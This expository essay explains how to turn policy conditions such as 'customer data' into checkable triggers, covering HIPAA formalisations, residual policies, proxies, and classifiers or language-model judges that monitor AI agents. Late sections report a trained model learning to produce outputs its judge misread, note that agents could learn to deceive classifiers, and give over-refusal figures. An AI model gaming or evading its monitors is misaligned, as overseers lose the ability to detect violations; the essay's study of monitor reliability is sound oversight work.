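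The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term *open texture* for a different problem. A word can be clear for every case that exists when the author writes the rule and unclear for a new one. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but its author may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Similarly, "customer data" might be clear for every file that the retailer holds today, but unclear when an engineer asks an agent to send a partner company a language model trained on customers' emails. Tests can show which emails went into the model and whether it can reproduce them. Those facts are useful, but someone still has to decide whether the clause covers models.

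Triggers that refer to a purpose, belief or intention depend on a *mental state*. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that the death resulted from a crime. Whether the doctor suspected a crime is usually a matter of fact, so more evidence helps. A note she wrote before contacting the police is good evidence, and stronger than her recollection nine months later. Even the note isn't conclusive, because she could have written it without suspecting anything.

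A rule that mentions a purpose can also leave unclear whom that purpose binds. HIPAA permits a hospital to give information to a public health authority for controlling disease. DeYoung and colleagues could not tell from the law whether the authority may then use the information only for that purpose or for any lawful purpose. Evidence of the hospital's intent would not settle this question.

A *counterfactual* trigger depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, an AI developer might write a rule for answers that "would give meaningful help to someone building a weapon". Investigators can read the answer in the log and may learn what the person did next, but they can't observe what that person would have achieved without the answer. Collecting more logs wouldn't solve this. Experiments with harmless tasks, like those Karnofsky describes, can provide some of the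 missing evidence if only a randomly chosen half of the volunteers are allowed to use the model. These experiments measure an average effect, so they suit a trigger about a model better than a trigger about one answer. The word "meaningful" is also vague, so people could still disagree about whether a result counts, such as volunteers with the model completing 12% more of the steps.

Some counterfactuals are easier to check. Under GLBA, an unrelated company that receives a customer's information from a bank may pass it on to another outsider only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. A program can check this by evaluating the same rules again with the bank as the sender, so nobody has to imagine a different history. The only real doubt DeYoung and colleagues found is whether the bank's hypothetical transfer must be lawful on the day of the actual one or at some earlier time.

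### Running a HIPAA clause through a program

DeYoung and colleagues formalised 84 HIPAA clauses about disclosing information. Of these, 58 permit a disclosure, 7 restrict one, and 19 are exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permission covers it and it satisfies every restriction that applies.

Their logic does not define purposes or beliefs. The clause about suspicious deaths contains a predicate called "believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime". This predicate is *uninterpreted*, meaning that the logic has no procedure for finding its value, so a person has to supply it.

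*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for formulas of this kind. The paper calls a predicate *objective* if a program can decide it from logs or databases, and *subjective* if it needs human input. Given a policy and a log, the algorithm, "reduce", substitutes "true" or "false" for each predicate the log can settle, leaves the others in place, and returns the result, called the *residual policy*.

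Suppose a hospital sends the police a message about a patient who died on Sunday. The clause has six conditions:

| Condition | Where the answer comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA covers the sender | Database of roles | True |
| The recipient is a law enforcement official | Database of roles | True |
| The patient has died | Patient register | True |
| The message carries protected health information | A tag that the sender attaches | True |
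| The purpose is to alert the police to the death | A person | Unknown |
| The sender believes that the death may have resulted from a crime | A person | Unknown |

All six conditions have to hold, so they form a chain joined by "and". The algorithm's output can then be simplified with a few rewriting rules. "True and A" becomes A, while "false and A" becomes false. For conditions joined by "or", "true or A" becomes true and "false or A" becomes A. Here four conditions drop out, and the residual policy is:

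> purpose-is-death-notification(message) ∧ believes-crime(hospital, patient)

The auditor has two questions left, both about one message. If the database had shown that the recipient was a journalist, the whole chain would have been false, and nobody would have needed to ask what the hospital believed. The disclosure might still have been lawful under one of the other 57 permissions.

A policy with a deadline may need several rounds of checking. In a simplified example from Garg and colleagues, an administrator in the records department must answer a person's request for her own information as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. After the first round, the residual policy requires someone in the records department to send Alice her record by day 33, and it keeps the original policy for other requests.

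On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The second run establishes that Bob has the right job and that he met the 30-day limit. It leaves three questions for a person:

- Did Bob's message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 7?

If the message turns out to contain something else, another reply by day 33 could still satisfy the policy, and the residual formula allows for this. The two feasibility questions concern days 3 and 7 because those are the days in the log. Nobody has to say whether Bob could have replied on day 5 unless a later version of the log includes that day.

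Garg and colleagues prove that "reduce" always finishes, that the residual policy gets the same verdict as the original on any later version of the log, and that it contains only predicates whose value the log leaves unknown. The first was the hardest to achieve because a HIPAA clause applies to every message anyone might send, and there are infinitely many possible messages. Each "for every" therefore needs a condition that picks out a finite number of cases. The program can look up the messages the hospital sent and read the tags on each one, but it can't start from a tag and list every message that might carry it.

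The condition that picks out the cases has to be objective. This held for 81 of the 84 clauses. In the other three, the condition was subjective, so Garg and colleagues had to treat the whole formula under the "for every" as a single question for a person. Every trigger should therefore include at least one logged event that tells the checker which cases to examine. An auditor can list the cases for "when an agent sends an email", but she wouldn't know where to start with "when a customer loses trust in the company".

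### When the log is incomplete

Garg and colleagues distinguish three reasons other than subjectivity that a predicate can be unknown. The event may be in the future, as with a notice that isn't due until tomorrow, the record may be on another system, or the log of past events may be incomplete. An auditor can wait for the event or ask for access to the other system, but she may never be able to fill the gaps in the log.

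Treating a missing entry as "false", as a simple Prolog program does, is safe only if the log is complete. In another of the paper's examples, A sends B a message about C's medication. The policy allows this if B is C's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if C consented beforehand. B isn't C's doctor and the log contains no consent, so the algorithm's output simplifies to "false", a violation, whatever the message's purpose. This result assumes that the log records every consent up to that date. If some patients consented on paper and those forms were never logged, the correct result is "unknown".

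### How much of HIPAA a program could check

Garg and colleagues counted the *atoms* in their 84 formulas. An atom is one predicate applied to particular things, such as "B is C's doctor". Of the 881 atoms, 578 are subjective, and their clause-by-clause table shows at least one subjective atom in 83 of the 84 clauses. A program could therefore settle 303 atoms, or 34%, as the law stands.

They estimate that organisations could make another 402 atoms mechanical with a little design effort, such as standardising the format of messages. That would bring the automatic share to 80%. A program could then settle every atom in 17 clauses, but the other 67 would still need a person for at least one atom. In six clauses the program could settle no atoms, though five of these contain only one.

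The 80% describes the text of the law and may be a poor guide to a hospital's workload. Garg and colleagues say that a better estimate would require data on how often each clause comes up, which they didn't have. The five longest clauses also raise the figure. They contain 314 of the 881 atoms, and without them the automatic share falls to about 73%. A follow-up, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports an implementation of "reduce" that was fast enough for practical use, but the logs were simulated.

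The researchers also left out parts of both laws that don't describe particular actions. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), the full version of the formalisation, gives the example of a GLBA section that tells agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records. No event triggers this duty. If the count included such sections, the subjective share would probably be higher.

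DeYoung and colleagues separately estimated how much human effort each of the 84 HIPAA clauses would require per disclosure. They judged that 17 would require none and another 30 would need a little work from a trained person who isn't an expert. The remaining 37 would take substantial work from experts such as doctors or lawyers, often because the clauses involve professional judgement or refer to other laws.

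Two of their proposals for reducing this work seem sound. GLBA requires banks to send customers a privacy notice every year, and a program can't judge whether a letter is an adequate notice. But a bank's lawyers can write and approve one letter, and then a program only has to recognise that letter. A hospital can limit its information desk to disclosing directory information and answering directory requests. The desk's setup then determines the purpose of every disclosure it makes.

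Tags are less reliable. In their formulas, Garg and colleagues treat "the message contains this patient's medical history" as subjective, but "the sender tagged the message as containing it" as objective. They note that a tag may be inaccurate. If a nurse tags a psychiatric history as "address", a program that relies on tags will process it as an address. So some of the automatic 80% depends on people tagging messages honestly and carefully.

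### Four ways to handle a semantic predicate

A tag is an example of a proxy, which is one of four common remedies for a predicate that a program can't evaluate. For "the file contains customer data", they might look like this:

| Remedy | Version for customer data | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The file contains more than ten postcodes | Fast and repeatable, so it can block an email | Errors in both directions, and people can work around it |
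| Enumerated list | Names, addresses, phone numbers and order numbers count | Everyone knows in advance what the rule covers | Misses whatever its author didn't think of |
| Named decision-maker | The privacy officer has logged a finding that the file contains customer data | Copes with new cases and leaves a clear record | Proves that she decided, but not that she was right |
| Residual policy | The program settles the other conditions and leaves this one to an auditor | Keeps the original meaning | No verdict until the auditor answers |

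A proxy is *over-inclusive* when it catches cases outside the rule's meaning and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases inside it. Most proxies are both. Suppose the retailer's agents send 1,000 messages in a month, of which 50 contain customer data. The test for more than ten postcodes flags 60 messages, and 35 of those contain customer data. The 25 false alarms are mostly lists of the retailer's own shops. The 15 misses are mostly files about a single person, such as one customer's history of complaints, and may well be more sensitive than anything the test catches.

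The retailer could lower the limit and flag any message with a postcode in it. Suppose the test now catches 48 of the 50 but flags 300 messages in all, so 252 are false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The extra flags may be acceptable in a report, but if each one holds up an email until a manager checks it, managers will probably start approving messages without reading them. Machine-learning classifiers and the computing-power thresholds that some laws use to pick out capable AI models are also proxies, and involve the same trade-off.

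A proxy's errors also change once people know about it. An employee who is tired of waiting for approvals can send a customer list in batches of ten. DeYoung and colleagues describe a similar loophole in GLBA. Its limit on passing information along applies to a company that "receives from a financial institution" the information. If that company lawfully passes the information to a second company, the limit doesn't apply to the second company because it didn't receive the information from a financial institution. They propose wording that covers any information that originated at a financial institution. This seems closer to the law's aim, but checking it requires a record of every transfer.

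With an enumerated list, the most important choice is what happens to items that aren't on it. HIPAA forbids any disclosure that its clauses don't permit, so a kind of disclosure that nobody had thought of is unlawful until someone adds a permission. GLBA allows such a disclosure until someone adds a ban. The retailer could take HIPAA's approach by treating everything in its customer database as customer data except for certain named fields. This would hold up some harmless files, but it would protect new fields as soon as they were added.

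Lists are easier to maintain if they consist of categories with subtypes. In the HIPAA formulas, medications belong to medical history, and psychotherapy notes are a kind of protected health information, so a restriction on the broad category also covers the narrow one. Somebody still has to decide where each new item belongs. Garg and colleagues assume that a program can check the hierarchy of data types, but they leave people to judge whether one purpose is a special case of another.

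If a rule gives the question to a named decision-maker, its trigger can be a documented decision, which any auditor can look for. For example, "the hospital suspects a crime" depends on a state of mind, so the rule can instead say "a doctor has signed a statement that she suspects a crime, with her reasons". Similarly, "the file contains customer data" can become "the privacy officer has found that the file contains customer data". The officer can also decide cases that no list anticipated, such as a language model trained on emails.

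But if the officer never makes a finding, the rule never applies, and the company complies without doing anything. The rule has to state who must ask her, how soon she must answer and what happens if she doesn't. For example, the email tool could hold a doubtful file for four hours and then, if she hasn't answered, treat it as customer data. The officer also shouldn't be someone who benefits from the transfer, and a second person should reread a sample of her findings, because the log can show only that she made them, not whether they were right.

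A residual policy keeps the meaning of the rule unchanged but delays the check. DeYoung and colleagues think this delay is often right for hospitals. A doctor in an emergency can't wait for someone to confirm the purpose of her request, so they recommend that the computer system treat the unknown conditions as met, give her access and leave the check to a later audit. This works for rules where someone can put a breach right, or at least punish it, afterwards. It doesn't suit the retailer if a single leaked file could do serious harm.

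"Reduce" can also run before an action. Datta and colleagues suggest adding the planned action to the log as if it had happened, then running "reduce" on the log. The result may be that the action is allowed, forbidden, or allowed on certain conditions, which the person can then check herself. An email tool for AI agents could use the same method and ask the manager only about the conditions that remain.

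If the retailer makes 400 transfers a week and each leaves two residual questions, somebody has to answer 800 questions a week. Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm, Regret Minimizing Audits, that recommends how often and how widely human auditors should check such conditions, based on the audit budget and the organisation's losses from violations. It adjusts its recommendations as results come in. Questions that nobody checks remain undecided, and an honest report would include their number.

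A company would probably combine these remedies. The retailer might treat a file as customer data if it includes any field on a list, and as harmless if it contains only text the company has already published. The privacy officer would rule on all other files, and an auditor would later read a sample from all three groups.

### When to leave a term open

Legal scholars distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. Precision is therefore worth the effort when similar cases come up often. The retailer's agents send files outside the company every day, so a precise definition of "outside" will soon save more work than it took to write. If the policy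 also has a clause about transfers that pose "an unusual risk to customers", and it comes up twice a year, defining every such risk in advance is likely to take more work than judging the two cases individually.

For some terms, every precise substitute makes the rule worse. DeYoung and colleagues point out that if the HIPAA clause on deaths didn't require hospitals to suspect a crime, it would let them give the police health information about anyone who had died. If the condition were instead "the death certificate records a homicide", the information would often come too late to alert the police, which is the clause's purpose. "The patient had injuries" would include accidental falls. The clause relies on a doctor's judgement because that is the best evidence available at the time.

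Precision can also have unwelcome side effects. DeYoung and colleagues imagine a strict reading of HIPAA that lets a recipient use information only for the purposes its sender listed. A doctor sends a blood sample to an outside laboratory and forgets to list billing. The laboratory can't charge the patient, so it doesn't complete the analysis, and the patient gets worse care. An open phrase such as "and related purposes" would have prevented this, but it would also have given a less scrupulous laboratory an excuse.

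Open terms can also close loopholes. People can get around any limit on the number of postcodes by splitting files. A clause that covers "any transfer arranged so as to avoid this rule" might stop them, though it depends on intent, which will sometimes be hard to prove.

The main argument against standards is that compliance with them is harder to check. If two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts, the person who has to follow the standard can't know in advance what it requires. The uncertainty also tends to favour whoever applies the standard first, which is usually the company when the standard is in its own safety policy. A program that has to decide in milliseconds whether to send an email can apply a standard only through a proxy.

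These objections are weaker if someone independent makes each decision and records the reasons, since other people can compare the decisions and challenge any that seem inconsistent. The records also show when a standard is ready to become a rule. The retailer could leave "customer data" undefined for its first three months and have the privacy officer write two sentences explaining her decision on each doubtful file. If 30 of her decisions concern couriers and all reach the same result, the company can add couriers to the list and stop asking her about them.

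## Classifiers and language models as triggers

The retailer could train a *classifier* instead of counting postcodes. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to give each input a score, say between 0 and 1. Or the retailer could use a *judge*, a general-purpose language model that is given the clause and the agent's record and outputs whether the file contains customer data. Both are still proxies, but they can detect cases that no word list would catch, such as a complaint that identifies a customer by describing her house.

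In the formula for the clause, data(x) now stands for:

> s_v(x) ≥ c

Here s is the score, v is the version of the classifier, and c is the cut-off. The rule now applies to files that score at least c under version v, whether or not they contain customer data. A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has no visible cut-off, but its answer also depends on the model version and the instructions the judge is given.

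Updating a classifier can change when a rule applies, even if the rule's text stays the same. A courier's spreadsheet might score 0.83 under version 3 of the classifier and 0.76 under version 4. If the rule requires approval for scores above 0.8 and the supplier installs version 4 over a weekend, the agent needs approval on Friday but not on Monday.

A careful company would treat the update as an amendment to the policy. It would name the version and the cut-off in the policy, run both versions on the same saved files before switching, and have the privacy officer read any files where the results differ. The log should also store each score with the number of the version that produced it, because the supplier may have withdrawn version 3 by the time an auditor arrives in December.

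### Choosing the definition, the examples and the cut-offs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned trigger that Anthropic built for its Claude models. It screens users' requests and the model's replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and blocks the exchange if a score passes a cut-off.

The written definition is a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted categories in plain English. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting mistaken refusals. The constitution's scope also matters. The classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points with a constitution about chemical weapons alone, while the same method gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with a different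 constitution that covered all four kinds of weapon.

A language model writes most of the labelled examples, both harmful and harmless, for the categories. The developers also have these texts translated and paraphrased, and add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. Examples can settle questions that the definition leaves open. If the retailer's training set contains 500 courier spreadsheets labelled "not customer data", the classifier will learn that courier spreadsheets don't count as customer data, even if nobody with authority decided that.

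Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points in false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier prototype that prioritized catching attacks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

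A company can also set two cut-offs and send everything between them to a person. Suppose the retailer blocks files that score above 0.9, passes those below 0.3 and sends the rest to the privacy officer. In a month with a million agent actions, 100 of which really are forbidden transfers, the result might look like this:

| Score | Forbidden transfers | Harmless actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
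| Above 0.9 | 60 | 20 | Blocked |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 35 | 5,000 | Privacy officer reads the file |
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 994,880 | Passed |

Three in four blocks are correct, but the officer has 5,035 files to read, and only one in 144 is a real case. At two minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours. The monitor's verdict on a file is "undecided" until she has read it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a more expensive language model in place of the officer, so a wider band uses more computing time.

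An "unsure" band makes published error rates harder to interpret. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter that protects AI agents from hostile instructions. In a single run, the filter had a false-positive rate of 11.70% or 1.51% and caught 94.77% or 0.80% of attacks, depending on how its decisions are counted. None of these figures shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer. The paper recommends publishing the referral rate alongside them.

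A judge may also refuse to answer. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three Claude models screened biological sequences for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered for almost every sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Counting these refusals as alarms, instead of leaving them out, changes the share of toxins caught by a factor of about ten. A rule that relies on a judge therefore has to state what happens when the judge refuses, and the company should revisit that choice whenever it changes models.

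### Rare cases

*Recall* is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. When real cases are rare, precision can be very low even if the other two figures look good. Take a million actions again, 100 of them forbidden transfers, and a classifier with a single cut-off and 95% recall:

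| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |

The classifier in the middle column is right about 99% of all actions and wrong in 99% of its alarms.

Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, precision is about 90% if 1,000 of the million transfers are forbidden, but about 9% if only ten are. So a company can't rely on another company's precision figure, even if both use the same classifier at the same cut-off.

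One easy improvement is to check the exact conditions first. Suppose only 20,000 of the million actions send anything to an outside address, and a program can identify them from the log. If the classifier checks only those, a 1% false-positive rate produces 199 false alarms instead of 9,999, and nearly a third of alarms are correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these actions look more like forbidden transfers than most actions do.

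Low precision also distorts statistics. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measures how many of the security rules that developers write into instruction files for a coding agent have a matching built-in control. Its classifier flagged every rule that human annotators accepted as having one, but only 35% of its flags were correct. The classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules had a matching control, compared with 4.4% under the annotators' strict standard. A company that reports a classifier's count of breaches without correcting it could be wrong by a similar factor.

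### Long tasks

If a classifier checks every step of a task and one alarm stops the agent, even a low false-positive rate per step can stop many harmless tasks. With a 1% rate and independent errors, the chance of wrongly stopping a task of 100 harmless steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.01% rate, it is about 1%.

Errors probably cluster in practice, because the same unusual vocabulary or file format tends to appear throughout a task. In the extreme case where the classifier is wrong about all 100 steps of a task or none of them, it wrongly blocks only 1% of tasks. At the opposite extreme, if every task had exactly one misread step, it would block every task. The average is one wrong flag per 100 steps in all these cases, so it doesn't show on its own how many tasks fail. Clustered errors leave most users unaffected but block the same few every time, even when they retry.

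When a classifier's errors cluster, it is more likely to miss every forbidden step in a task. If errors were independent, a classifier with 95% recall would miss five forbidden transfers in a row about three times in ten million. If the five transfers are so similar that the classifier catches all or none, it misses all five one time in twenty. To find out which case applies, a developer has to measure errors per task as well as per step.

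### Constitutional classifiers in use

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Claude blocked 95% of attacks of kinds absent from the training data when it had the chemical-weapons classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The researchers assembled these attacks themselves, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what determined attackers would try. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

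Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a much cheaper version. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes. If the probe's score passes a cut-off, a separate classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table compares it with three other designs, including a rebuilt version of the earlier one:

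| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies (earlier design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In 1,736 estimated hours of attacks by hired testers, the last design showed one serious weakness, the lowest rate per attempt of the four.

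The refusal rates include both correct and mistaken refusals. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If 100 of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the system caught 95 of them, 405 refusals would be mistaken and precision would be 19%. That precision may be acceptable when an error means one refused answer and the harm at stake is a weapon, but the retailer might not accept it for late parcels.

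The design also addresses false flags in long tasks. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word), and a single flag stops the rest of the reply. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, almost no reply of 1,000 tokens would get through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't stop a reply by itself. They also found that the probe and the separate classifier rank attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers do. This helps explain why combining them works well, since a second classifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

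### How far judges agree with people and with themselves

Most studies of judges report how often the judge and human annotators give the same verdict. When violations are rare, this figure is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares a committee of three language models with human annotators on 30 runs of AI agents. They agreed on 24 runs (80%), but a committee that never reported a violation would have agreed with the humans on 25. The committee found only one of the five violations that the humans found.

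*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "violation", then:

> κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

In the insurance study, the humans reported 5 violations and the committee reported 3, which makes q about 0.77 and κ about 0.14. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before the two human annotators resolved their differences, their κ with each other on the same runs was 0.52.

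Results vary widely between tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge decided whether chatbot responses violated specific rubric items. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76), so replacing a person with the judge would have made little difference.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had the opposite experience in *PROBE*, which tests whether a flight-booking agent obeys 20 policies. Ordinary programs check 16 of these, and a judge originally helped to check the other four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 instances of those four policies and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.985), but the judge matched them on only 39.6% (κ = 0.084). Its precision was 65% for the policy that the agent must mention premium options and zero for the policy that it must get explicit confirmation before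 changing a booking.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. Three annotators labelled 200 instances of coding agents' behaviour, and language models agreed well with them on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment. The models did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. Whether an agent got confirmation before changing a booking similarly depends on the order of events. A program can check much of this by comparing log entries, so the judge only needs to decide whether a particular message amounts to a confirmation.

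A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts on the same case. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of agents' behaviour and a written safety policy, then changed only the policy. Some versions reworded the policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed, and others were deliberately stricter or more lenient. The researchers also ran identical prompts three times, using the setting meant to minimise randomness.

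| Judge | Identical reruns that disagree | Extra verdict changes after equivalent rewording | Verdict changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The middle column shows changes beyond those that reruns alone would produce. Of the equivalent rewordings, moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front changed the most verdicts in three of the five models (9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini). Rearranging a policy's "unless" clauses for readability may therefore change some verdicts. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts.

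In Weng and colleagues' tests, a real change of threshold in a policy altered several times as many of the judges' verdicts as a cosmetic change did, almost always in the expected direction. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that judges react with comparable strength to both. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, showed no extra changes after rewording, but it still gave different verdicts in about one in 16 pairs of reruns. The test deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rate on a company's ordinary traffic is probably lower.

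Judges can also disagree with each other. In the same study, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages, and finds that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. A company that uses a judge should therefore test it on its own policy and in its own languages. Weng and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Judge Card" with such results, the model snapshot and the test date.

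### Learned predicates in a temporal-logic monitor

A monitor can use a learned predicate just as it uses any other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace. It turns the messages into true-or-false predicates, then checks rules about their order in temporal logic. Once the predicates have values, the rest of the check is exact.

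However, errors in the predicates carry through to the verdict. Suppose separate judges decide whether a file contains customer data, whether the customer asked for the transfer, and whether a message from the manager was an approval. The monitor reports a breach only if the first judge outputs "yes" and the other two output "no". If the third judge misclassifies a single message as an approval, the monitor reports a broken rule as kept. If each judge is right 95% of the time on real breaches and their errors are independent, the monitor reports about 86% of breaches.

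*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for reasoning about unreliable traces, in which observations can be lost, repeated, reordered or changed before they reach the monitor. The logic can express whether a requirement is immune to a given kind of disturbance, and whether a monitor's verdict on it remains trustworthy. A judge's mistake resembles a changed observation, since it replaces a true entry with a false one. The logic can show which rules such an error could affect. For example, one isolated false alarm triggers a rule that reacts to any alarm, but not a rule that reacts to three alarms within ten steps. The logic doesn't show how often errors will affect a rule.

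Robots have a similar problem because their cameras produce images instead of log entries. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that the learned modules that turn images into true-or-false statements are often resource-intensive and brittle, and may not match the intended meaning. They instead define predicates on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images, and combine those predicates with the usual operators for time. In robot manipulation tasks, the resulting verdicts closely matched what happened. Their approach removes one translation step, but the embeddings are also learned, so changing the network still changes the rule.

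### Is such a rule formal?

Researchers disagree about whether a rule with learned predicates counts as formal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over basic true-or-false statements taken from an agent's actions and states. The definition doesn't specify how to determine whether those statements are true, so the rule □(data(x) → ◇⁻approve(x)) is formal under it whether the value of data(x) comes from a database or from a judge.

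When a rule's trigger relies on a classifier, a guarantee about the formula may cover less than readers expect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% conformance for a system that prevents agents from making tool calls in a forbidden order. A program can read the order of tool calls from the log. If the same system relied on a classifier with 95% recall to recognise customer data, it could conform perfectly to its formula and still let one customer file in twenty leave without approval.

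Some researchers therefore want to keep learned components out of the verdict. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that building monitors and enforcing their verdicts must remain formal. It gives language models a supporting role, such as predicting likely next events, and falls back on ordinary monitoring when their suggestions can't be verified. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that neural classifiers can't explain why they flagged an action. Their system also learns from labelled traces, but uses the labels to revise readable rules, such as "block destructive commands unless they target temporary files". Each predicate in those rules is an ordinary program. This works well where such programs exist, but it is harder to see what program would recognise a customer from a description of her house.

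Defenders of learned predicates can answer that ordinary monitors also depend on imperfect instruments. An aircraft's airspeed sensor sometimes fails, but engineers still write formal requirements about airspeed. They measure how often the sensor is wrong and design the aircraft to tolerate those errors. A company could do the same with a classifier and adopt a second rule that anyone with the log and enough time can check, such as "the false-positive rate on last month's traffic must be below 0.01%".

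Measuring a classifier's error rates can take too much time to be practical. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an auditor needs a random sample of about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms. Recall, the share of forbidden actions the classifier catches, is even harder to measure because those actions are rare. If 100 in a million actions are forbidden transfers, a random sample of 10,000 actions contains one on average. Developers therefore mostly measure recall on cases they have made up, as Anthropic did. Even if a classifier caught 95 of 100 real cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

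The second rule also needs a different notation. As *SoK* points out, the temporal logic that TemporalGuard uses can't directly express a limit on an error rate over a moving window, because it can't do arithmetic. A program can easily do the calculation, though it needs correct labels from people.

A more serious objection is that a classifier's error rate depends on the cases it is given. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, both the earlier design and the single classifier had cut-offs that gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but on Anthropic's real traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. That change was harmless. However, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would have met more of them than the average rate implies.

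The cases a judge sees may also shift because someone benefits from its errors. In the flight-booking study, Mishra and colleagues trained a model to find policy violations and based its reward partly on the judge's verdicts. With one training method, the judge reported 133 missing confirmations at an early stage and 302 later. A program that checked the same records confirmed none of them. The model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. This did not happen with a second training method. An agent rewarded in training for avoiding alarms could learn to produce real violations that the judge misses.

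Unlike the air that an airspeed sensor measures, an agent can learn in training to deceive a classifier. A measured error rate is good evidence about cases like those in the sample, as long as people and agents don't adapt to the classifier. To notice when they do, the retailer would have to draw a new random sample every month, include actions that the classifier passed, and keep the labelled files away from anyone who trains the agent. After a change to the agent, the classifier or the judge's instructions, the retailer should measure the error rate again before it lets the predicate block anything.

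## How to define the consequence

A well-measured trigger shows when a rule applies. The rule also needs to specify what must happen next, but many policies include only a phrase such as "appropriate measures will be taken".

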